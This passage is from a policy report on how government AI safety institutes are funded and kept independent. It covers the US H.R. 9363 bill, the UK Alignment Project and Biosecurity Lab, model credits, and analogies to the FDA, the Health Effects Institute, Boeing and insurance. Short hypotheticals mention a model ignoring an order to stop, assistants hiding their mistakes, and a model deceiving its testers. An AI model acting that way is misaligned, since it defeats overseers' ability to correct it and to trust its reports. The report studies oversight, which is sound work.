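Members of both parties want Congress to give the centre a legal basis. On 18 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three other Republicans. A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 (*Full Committee Markup*).

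The bill would create a centre inside NIST under a fourth name, the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up and then amended, would have the centre measure risks to national and economic security, test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would have no power to make or enforce rules. The law would expire five years after it took effect unless Congress renewed it.

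One clause would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gave the centre for its work to regulate the related activity. It would also bar anyone from publishing that information without the company's consent. This should encourage companies to be open, but it could leave regulators worse informed than the centre's scientists. If a developer told the centre that its model sometimes ignored an order to stop, a state regulator investigating that problem would have to discover it independently.

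Under the bill, the secretary of commerce, acting through an under secretary, would choose a director with suitable experience. The bill sets no fixed term and does not require the secretary to give reasons for a dismissal, so the department could still remove a director within days. It does give the centre a lawful route to the White House, because the director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. This would give the centre much of the influence that supporters of the October move want, while its staff continued to work for NIST.

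The committee discussed money more than independence. The bill authorises $20m a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre has now. Authorisation only permits the spending, and Congress has to provide the money through a separate appropriation. Obernolte called the $20m in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100m a year, slightly more than AISI's regular budget. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed and that this should be clearer when the bill was ready for the full House.

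Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps exceed even the amounts in the proposed amendments, but he wanted to avoid anything that would hold up the bill.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill lets the secretary set aside the usual federal pay rules for up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice president. That addresses the uncompetitive salaries that the Government Accountability Office blamed for the shortage of AI specialists. The centre could hire other staff at normal rates, but 15 is few compared with AISI's 100 or more technical staff. The committee also approved an amendment that adds to the centre's work by requiring it to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

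H.R. 9363 seems to have gone no further than committee approval. The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists that approval, on 25 June, as the last action. If the House and Senate don't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

A larger bill could achieve the same thing. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have written the centre into law with $100m a year for 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups attacked the draft because it would also have overridden many state AI laws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft developed into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются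 закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* that House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI bill before the new Congress met. The bill it described included the same $100m a year for the centre.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws than the federal one, but she had not released bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so she has little reason to hurry. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership, has his own bill, which would also write the centre into law.

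Hardly anyone in these negotiations objects to giving the centre a legal basis. It still lacks one because the biggest bills that include it would also settle whether states may regulate AI, and the parties disagree about that. H.R. 9363 deals only with the centre, which may be why it passed the committee with no votes against.

For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee has recommended about $81 billion for the departments and agencies in the Commerce bill. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and elsewhere. The recommendation provides no money until both chambers agree on a final bill. Five weeks into the 2027 fiscal year, the Associated Press still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

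### Arrangements in other countries

Other governments have made different choices. The table shows how each body began and its budget, if the government announced a clear figure at the start. Some of these budgets will have changed since.

| Body | Where it sits | Legal footing | Announced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, January 2024; enforces parts of the EU AI Act | – |
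| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | Government decision, November 2024 | C$50m over five years |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Government decision, February 2024 | – |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | A state electronics research institute | Opened November 2024; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it | – |
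| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, May 2024 | S$50m for the host centre (2022) |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | Government decision, November 2025 | A$29.9m |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of existing universities and institutes | Association, launched February 2025 | – |

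The European AI Office is the clearest example of combining research with regulation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The office therefore depends less on developers' goodwill than AISI does. But it has to enforce a detailed law as well as study the technology, and people who are good at one task may not enjoy the other.

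Canada's C$50m comes to about US$7m a year, even less than CAISSI has. Singapore put its institute in a university, where scientists are used to publishing without a minister's permission. But a university has its own reasons to stay on good terms with technology companies, which may pay for its laboratories and hire its graduates.

### Independence from ministers

Taxpayers fund the core budgets of AISI and CAISI, so no developer can close either by refusing to pay, but neither institute is independent of politicians. In 2025 both governments changed their institute's name and emphasis without needing a vote in the legislature. The American administration then removed a director within days and, if the autumn reports are right, had senior staff answer to the White House as well. AISI has faced less upheaval and has more money and staff, but that is because ministers value it. It is still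 part of a department, so a future British government could make most of the same changes. Kyle seems to have recognised this weakness, since he said in November 2024 that legislation would turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

Ministers can properly have some say in what a government institute studies, but not in what it finds. Voters elect governments partly to decide how to spend public money, and they can reject a minister's choice to favor research on biological weapons over research on bias. However, a minister who controls the topics can avoid a bad result by never commissioning the study, just as a developer can when it tests its own model. Publishing the research agenda, and each change to it, would at least let outsiders notice that a topic had disappeared.

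Political control can also give developers indirect influence over a publicly funded tester, because they can lobby the politician who directs it. The critics of CAISSI's new reporting line fear this kind of lobbying, and refusing company money doesn't prevent it.

An institute's safeguards have to match the ways politicians can apply pressure. A multi-year budget makes it harder to punish a report with a cut, and a fixed term makes it harder to replace a director who refuses to change a report. Requiring ministers to put instructions in writing would discourage calls like the one in the hospital example, because the adviser would know that a committee of Congress might later read the request. H.R. 9363 would secure the American centre's existence for five years and require an annual report to Congress, but it includes none of these safeguards. Obernolte's $100m would not have supplied them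 either. Requiring the secretary of commerce to give Congress written reasons for dismissing a director would cost almost nothing, and whoever reintroduces the bill in 2027 could add that requirement in one sentence.

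## Funding outside researchers when developers contribute

A government institute can't do all the research it needs, so it also pays universities and non-profits to do some of it. It may invite companies and philanthropies to contribute, which is called co-funding and pays for more studies at the same cost to taxpayers. But co-funding also gives developers a role in a programme that exists partly to produce evidence independent of them.

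### How a co-funder could influence a grant programme

A grant programme starts with an agenda, a list of problems the funder wants studied. A developer that helps fund the programme and has a say in the agenda can ask for research it needs, or leave out research that might hurt its sales. If the agenda omits the question of how often AI assistants hide their own mistakes, no team will apply to study it, and outsiders will probably not notice the gap.

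The funder then publishes a call for applications, which sets who may apply, how much they can ask for and how long a project may last. These terms also affect the results. A six-month limit favours quick experiments, and an offer of free computing from one supplier favours projects that run on that supplier's machines.

Next, reviewers score the applications. A co-funder could supply some of the reviewers or add a criterion, such as usefulness to industry. When awards are made, a co-funder that chooses which projects to support can pass over those that are awkward for it. The government may still fund them if it has money left.

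A company that co-funds research may ask to see a paper before publication. That is reasonable if the paper describes a way to break into a system that people are using, because the company needs time to fix the flaw. But the company could also use the delay to release a new model and then dismiss the finding as out of date.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project, one example of this arrangement, opened in July 2025 with just over £15m from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 more backers had joined and the total had passed £27m. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international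 coalition to safeguard AI development*. If they shared the whole £27m, they would receive an average of £450,000 each.

The coalition has published only some of the individual contributions.

| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business | Up to £5m in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing; no amount announced |
| Microsoft | "Support"; no amount announced |
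| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Up to $1m, for Canadian research |

CIFAR, the research organisation that handles Canada's money, provided the Canadian figure, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Anthropic's contribution. Other backers include ARIA, the Australian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the investment firm Sympatico Ventures. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total. The companies' combined share could be much larger, but nobody outside the coalition can calculate it, partly because the announcements do not make clear whether the £27m includes the AWS credits.

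AISI runs most of the selection. Its researchers, called research sponsors, score the initial applications, then spend a few weeks helping shortlisted teams improve their proposals. A separate panel assesses the full applications, and a selection board decides. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that research sponsors may not sit on the final panel, in case they favour the teams they have helped. AISI also considers conflicts of interest from the first round of scoring.

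AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that each backer "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". A developer in the coalition could therefore score proposals for research on the kind of product it makes. AISI does not explain how much weight these scores carry or which backers scored applications in the first round.

OpenAI denies having influenced the selection. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the grant as paying for more of the projects that had already passed expert review. The timing supports this, since full applications closed in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its money the following February, too late to shape the call. At the average grant, its £5.6m would pay for about 12 projects. A backer that joins before the next call will have more opportunity to influence it, whether or not it tries to.

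The money is also less pooled than the single total suggests. AISI's guidance distinguishes projects it funds directly from those other backers fund. The UK's technology department publishes its standard grant agreement and does not negotiate it, but AISI's *How to apply* warns applicants that other backers may set different terms. Researchers can therefore look up the obligations of a government grant in advance, whereas a company's money may come with an agreement that the public can't read.

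Those differences could affect publication. When applicants asked whether they would need a backer's approval to publish, AISI answered that restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money. It expected ordinary reporting rules for grants, but said that projects backed by venture capital might have to consider commercially sensitive information. (Venture capital investors buy part of a young company and hope to profit from its growth. The Alignment Project offers such investment to businesses, as well as grants to universities and non-profits.)

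AISI's published rules neither guarantee backers early access to results nor forbid it. Researchers own what they produce, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The licence could help a useful safety method spread quickly. It might also let a backer use the method, and the rules are unclear on whether the backer would have to wait for publication.

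### Advisers and the research agenda

Seven outside advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the Alignment Project, according to the UK AI Security Institute. They include Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award in computer science. They also include Sydney Levine, who works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. Kolter was an adviser more than six months before OpenAI became a backer.

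One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded. It is developing a "Scientist AI", which would assess claims without pursuing goals of its own. There is no evidence that Bengio helped to choose LawZero, and the advisers' stated job is to set the programme's direction rather than select grant recipients. Alignment is a small field, so a programme that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer or an applicant would lose some of its best advisers. AISI could keep them and publish which discussions each adviser stayed out of.

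The agenda itself gives companies little reason to interfere. AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to build systems that do not attempt them. Most developers would like answers to both questions. For instance, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how people could control AI systems. A theorem from that project is unlikely to drive away OpenAI's customers. Co-funding is most risky for studies that could seriously harm a backer's business, such as a comparison of which company's assistant most often deceives its users.

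The Alignment Project also shows that voluntary money may not last. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and the backers may have had nothing to do with it. But a coalition of more than a dozen organisations has to agree to continue, whereas a compulsory levy on developers would keep raising money even if they disliked the latest results.

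### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government relied much more heavily on developers for its AI Biosecurity Lab, which it announced on 24 October 2026. The lab will use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100m, OpenAI has promised £100m in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100m in model credits. Model credits are prepaid use of a developer's models, given instead of cash.

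OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide access to capable models, OpenAI through its Rosalind Biodefense programme and Anthropic with added technical support. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), Google DeepMind will join research projects and "look to provide" access to its models, which is weaker than a promise. Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will share its models and expertise.

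The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit with "up to £300mn" in backing. Two developers would provide two-thirds of that sum, whereas OpenAI provides a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is not cash and that the government named no director, site or start date. The government has promised a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities, but has not yet named them.

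### Why credits are worth less than cash

The company that gives a credit also sets the price of what the credit buys. In an invented case, a developer charges £10 to analyse a batch of genetic data, and the analysis costs it £3 in electricity and computing. A credit of £100m covers 10 million analyses:

£100m ÷ £10 = 10 million analyses

10 million × £3 = £30m

The developer announces a gift of £100m, but it costs the developer at most £30m in electricity and computing, and less if the lab doesn't use all the credit. The developer also loses some income if the lab would otherwise have paid for the analyses. If the developer raised its price to £12.50, the same credit would cover only 8 million analyses. A price cut would let the lab run more, but the lab has no control over the price.

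Credits also tie the research to the donor's products. The lab can't use them to hire a virologist, buy a DNA sequencer or pay for a rival's model. Suppose a free model, run on the lab's own computers, would do a job nearly as well as Anthropic's. If the lab had £1m in cash, it might use the free model and spend the money on staff, but if it had £1m in credits, it would probably use Anthropic's. After two years, its software and its scientists' habits would be built around that model, and Anthropic would be well placed to keep the lab as a customer when the credits ran out.

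Having two donors reduces this problem because the lab can move some work from one to the other. It does not help if a third developer has a better model than either donor's.

Finally, a company may be able to withdraw credits or the access that makes them useful. The public version of a model may refuse detailed questions about dangerous viruses, which is why biosecurity researchers need special access. If the company cancelled that access but left the credits in place, the lab could have millions of pounds in credits for a model that wouldn't answer its questions. Even a friendly company may retire an old model, and the lab could no longer repeat its experiments on it.

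Cloud credits create a milder form of the same dependence. After OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, warned against relying too much on foreign technology companies that control the infrastructure (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026). Boost has an interest of his own because he competes with Amazon and Microsoft, but the dependence is no less real. The British government is accepting more such gifts. Stan reports that in October the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250m of computing to UK research on AI safety, again instead of cash.

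The credits are still valuable, because the lab will need a lot of computing and would otherwise have to buy it with public money. But the government shouldn't count a pound of credits as equal to a pound of cash. It could instead value the credits at what the lab would have paid for them if nobody had given them. If that were £60m, the lab's backing would be worth £160m to it rather than £300m.

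### If the lab's findings count against a giver

The lab's first two tasks do not include judging its backers' models, but it will find this hard to avoid. In another hypothetical case, its scientists test several models on old hospital records to see which would have detected an outbreak soonest, and Anthropic's comes last. Hospitals choosing a system would want to know that. Anthropic could fairly ask the lab to check its method, but it would also know that the lab hoped to renew its credits.

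A more serious case would be if the lab found that one of OpenAI's models could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The lab should then keep the details secret while it warned the company, AISI and ministers. But OpenAI could use the same argument to suggest keeping even the model's failure secret. The lab would also need continued access to check whether a new version had fixed the problem.

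The Cabinet Office's announcement includes no rule for either case. It gives the lab a role in informing the regulation of AI-designed medicines, so findings about a backer's model could affect public rules as well as sales. The £100m in public money would let the lab keep its staff if a company left, but much of their work might stop until they rebuilt it around another model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to want better defences against biological attack, including the damage to their own businesses if somebody used their models to carry one out, so their interest in the lab does not show that they intend to interfere. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic, praised the lab in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). Clifford was previously the prime minister's AI adviser, so the government has close ties to one of the lab's main donors. These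 ties make cooperation easier, but they also make it more awkward for the lab to embarrass the donor.

### What the evidence on sponsors shows

The best evidence on sponsors' influence comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed it for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. They looked for papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and found 75. They then calculated risk ratios:

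risk ratio = share of sponsored studies with a favourable result ÷ share of other studies with a favourable result

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), which would turn 50 out of 100 into 67. For harmful side effects, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval from 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to settle whether sponsorship mattered, because it included 1, which would mean no difference.

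Poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also make its drug look better even when its trials are well run, by comparing the drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

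The review does not prove that the money caused the whole difference, because drug companies may sponsor trials mainly when they already expect a product to work. Some of their better results would then reflect better products. But a reader who sees only the published paper can't tell how much of the difference this explains, so the sponsor's name is still useful information.

Applying the figure of 1.27 to AI would be a mistake, because most of the medical studies tested whether a product sold by the sponsor worked. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer paying for an evaluation of its own model, or providing the credits used to run it. The Biosecurity Lab could easily end up doing such an evaluation. A mathematician with an Alignment Project grant, however, has no product to test, and most of the money comes through a government body.

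In other ways, AI research may be more exposed than medicine. Many countries require companies to register drug trials in advance, so outsiders can notice when a trial's results never appear. AI developers have no general duty to register evaluations. But outsiders may be able to repeat a test on a public model in an afternoon, while repeating a drug trial can take years. They lose that check if the test needs special access, as much biosecurity research does.

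Studies of industry funding in AI have mostly measured how much attention the funded work receives, not whether it favours the sponsor. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) studied about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Industry-funded papers were more likely to become highly cited and increasingly cited other industry-funded work. Companies may back stronger researchers, whose work would have been highly cited anyway. The pattern still matters to a public funder, because researchers who mostly read industry-funded papers may come to regard the industry's questions as the important ones.

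### Philanthropic money

Philanthropies don't sell AI models, so they don't lose customers over a bad result, but they can still influence which questions researchers ask, and their donors may own shares in developers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy set up Schmidt Sciences, which backs the Alignment Project. Good Ventures, which helped fund the NSF programme on safe AI systems, is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Anthropic named both Schmidt and Moskovitz among its investors when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. The announcement doesn't show what either man owns today, but a programme that asks companies to declare their interests should ask its philanthropic backers to do the same.

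Critics have mostly objected to the philanthropies' priorities. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, the main adviser on Good Ventures' giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics he cited feared that the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms, such as bias, and toward possible future catastrophes. The same could happen in research. If two or three donors pay for most work on a subject, a young scientist who disagrees with them about which dangers matter may have trouble building a career.

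Defenders of philanthropic donors can reply that these donors paid for research on severe AI risks when few governments would, and that somebody has to choose priorities. A philanthropy can also fund a study that would hurt every developer, which no developer has reason to do. These are good reasons to take the money, but not to let the donor choose the projects or see results early. It makes sense to apply the same rule to all donors, because company and philanthropic money can't always be kept apart. Renaissance Philanthropy, for example, helps to administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

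### Terms that reduce the risk

Pooling means that every backer pays into one fund without choosing projects, which weakens the threat of withdrawal. If OpenAI alone paid for an unwelcome study and then stopped, the study would lose all its money. If OpenAI left a pooled fund of £27m, the fund would lose about a fifth and could still finish that study. Payment in advance would remove even this threat. The drawback of pooling is that some backers will give only to particular causes. Canada's institute, for instance, can justify spending Canadian taxpayers' money on Canadian researchers more easily than on researchers in Oxford. Restricting money by country does little harm, but a developer should not be able to restrict its money to topics it likes.

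Under blind allocation, neither the people choosing projects nor the researchers who win funding know whose money pays for each project. Researchers will still know which companies are in the coalition, so the blinding is never complete. But a team can't easily please its sponsor if it doesn't know whether its money came from OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences or the British taxpayer. To adopt blind allocation, the Alignment Project would have to end the rule that lets each backer score applications by its own criteria.

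No backer should have a veto over topics, researchers or findings. A company can still give advice if the programme publishes it and someone else decides. Researchers need a written right to publish. The agreement could give a company 30 days to correct factual errors and fix security flaws, after which the researchers would publish without its consent. If full publication would help someone make a weapon, an official with no stake in the company should decide what to leave out, but the researchers should at least be able to report that the model failed.

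A developer that gives credits for its models should also promise a fixed amount of use instead of a sum at its own prices, keep each tested version available for a set period, and give up the right to cancel access because of a finding. It should let the lab receiving the credits exchange some of them for cash or for use of a rival's model. Companies may refuse to allow such exchanges, since they give credits partly to win future customers. If one refuses, the government will know more about why it offered the credits.

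All of this should be in public contracts, with prices or security details removed where necessary. DSIT, the department that funds AISI, already publishes its model agreement for the Alignment Project and could require other backers to do the same. The Biosecurity Lab had no announced start date in October, so the government can still settle the terms before scientists build their work on the donated models.

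## Making developers pay without letting them choose the checker

A government can require developers to pay by law instead of relying on their gifts. That removes the risk that a company will stop giving, but the government still has to decide who picks the checkers. If a developer picks them and can replace them the next year, they may depend on it as much as a laboratory that runs on its credits.

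### Five ways to pay

| Method | Who sets the sum | Who picks the checker | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Legislature | Public body | Legislature |
| Compulsory levy | Legislature, or an agency within legal limits | Public body | Legislature |
| Fee for each review | Legislature or agency | Agency | Legislature; also the developer, if reviews are voluntary |
| Auditor hired by the developer | Developer and auditor, by negotiation | Developer | Developer |
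| Compulsory insurance | Insurer sets the premium; the law sets the minimum cover | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, by changing insurer; insurer, by refusing cover |

General taxation keeps developers furthest from the money, but it also produced the $10m a year on which CAISSI has to test the world's largest developers. A levy could raise much more. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion. A levy of 0.1% on that sum would raise:

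0.001 × $65bn = $65m

$65m ÷ $10m = 6.5

One company would then pay 6.5 times CAISSI's whole allocation. The $65 billion is a reported, unaudited run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. A fast-growing company has usually earned much less than its run rate over the previous 12 months, so a levy based on last year's audited accounts would raise less at first.

A percentage levy also gives the overseer a bigger budget whenever developers sell more. The legislature can avoid this by fixing the budget first, then dividing it among developers by their share of sales. If the budget were $65m, a developer with 40% of the industry's sales would pay $26m, however much the industry sold. Illinois has adopted a small version of this, in which a state agency may charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering the state's new AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and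 colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

Charging a fee for each review makes developers pay for the work they cause. But the agency then earns more by attracting more reviews, and if the scheme is voluntary, a developer that disliked its last review can skip the next one. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a similar incentive and courted fee-paying banks with lax regulation. Fees are safer where the company can't choose another reviewer.

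### Drug companies and the FDA

US drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. In the 2026 fiscal year an application with clinical data cost about $4.7m, and companies also pay annual fees for drugs already on the market. The fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The FDA assigns the reviewers, and a company pays the same fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug.

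The companies do influence the terms. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and what the agency will do in return. Most of its promises concern speed. For example, it aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review.

The FDA did approve drugs faster. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 19 in 2001. It also found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference too small to show that the fees made medicines less safe.

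Deadlines may do more harm than that average suggests. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The estimate is imprecise because such withdrawals are rare. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but kept their main conclusion.

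The original law also restricted the fees to reviewing applications, so the FDA could not use them to monitor drugs after approval until Congress began to allow it in 2002. Companies had agreed to pay for quicker decisions, and for ten years taxpayers had to fund the search for side effects that appeared later. A fee for testing AI models before release could leave the same gap. If developers negotiated a 30-day deadline in return for their money, the testers would have a strong reason to finish on time but no budget for monitoring the model after its release.

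### Vehicle makers and the Six Cities study

The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, pays for research on how air pollution harms people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) provides about half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers provide the rest. The companies pay voluntarily, so this is co-funding, not a levy, but the institute keeps both sponsors out of scientific decisions. An independent board runs it, and its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One committee of scientists selects the studies. A separate committee, which had no part in the selection, reviews the results, and the institute publishes that committee's comments alongside each study.

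The arrangement faced its hardest test over a Harvard study that followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. The researchers reported in 1993 that, after allowing for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). The EPA relied on this study, among others, when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because the researchers had promised to keep participants' medical details confidential.

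Harvard then asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential data, checked it against the original records and tested other explanations for the deaths. In 2000 it put the difference between the two cities at 28%, close to Harvard's 26%. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less schooling, which the original study had not highlighted.

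Industry groups kept opposing the limits, but it became much harder to claim that Harvard had miscalculated. People who distrusted the EPA took the result seriously because half of the institute's money came from companies that would have preferred a different answer. A dispute over whether a new model tried to deceive its testers could be handled the same way, with an outside team examining records that the developer can't publish.

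The comparison is limited because the Six Cities study concerned pollution in general, and no vehicle maker's product launch depended on it. An AI evaluation often concerns one company's model in the month of its release, when the company has the most reason to fight the result. A three-year reanalysis would also come too late, because the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

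### Boeing's employees as government checkers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to inspect every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. Under the system in force from 2009, Boeing paid and appointed these employees. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff to oversee about 1,500 of them.

Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The company made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn how much had changed. In October 2018, a faulty reading activated the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The same failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

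In 2020, investigators for the House Transportation Committee described cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew of a problem and didn't tell the agency. The investigators also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing made serious design mistakes and left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and the FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer. When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers appoint, and banned managers from interfering with them. A government that can't do all the checks itself can still choose who does them, but it needs enough experts of its own to notice when the checkers' reports leave something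 out.

### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body, licensed by the state, that checks whether developers meet safety outcomes the state has set. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than officials do, and that bodies competing for business would update their methods faster than a legislature can change a law.

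The idea of licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI developers has spread quickly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act in Congress would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has set up a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from an approved IVO would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

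The essay objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs. Suppose one licensed IVO runs 200 tests over ten weeks, and another runs 60 over three weeks, just enough to keep its licence. A developer in a hurry will choose the second. The first will lose clients until it cuts its tests too, even though nobody has offered a bribe or falsified a result.

Repeat business adds to the pressure. If an IVO earns $2m a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for nine more years, a harsh report puts $18m at risk. A lax IVO could also lose its licence, and with it every client. That should deter some IVOs, but Arthur Andersen also had its whole business to lose when it audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid the firm $52m in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and collapsed the next year. The threat of losing a licence works only if the state finds out that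 a check was poor, and to do that it needs its own specialists, as the FAA did.

### The insurance alternative

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. The insurer has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. A developer can still choose its insurer, but it gains less by looking for a lenient one.

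This works best for accidents of a size that insurers can pay for. A disaster could cost far more than any policy covers, and an insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above its limit. Take a developer with $1bn of cover and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100bn of damage:

expected loss to the public and the insurer together = 0.001 × $100bn = $100m a year

expected payout by the insurer = 0.001 × $1bn = $1m a year

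A precaution that removed the danger for $5m a year would be a bargain for society, but the insurer would not demand it because the insurer would save only $1m. The developer's own assets might cover some of the remaining $99bn, but a company that would go bankrupt after $30bn of damage has nothing more to lose from the next $70bn.

Insurers also set premiums by looking at past claims, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. One flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas a car insurer can count on most of its customers not crashing at once. And an insurer pays only if the developer is legally liable, which may be hard to prove when a criminal used the developer's model along with several other tools.

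US law requires each nuclear reactor site to carry $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators must contribute, up to a total of about $16bn. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch each other's safety. The public would still bear losses above the limit, so insurance can supplement inspection of the worst risks but not replace it.

### California and Illinois

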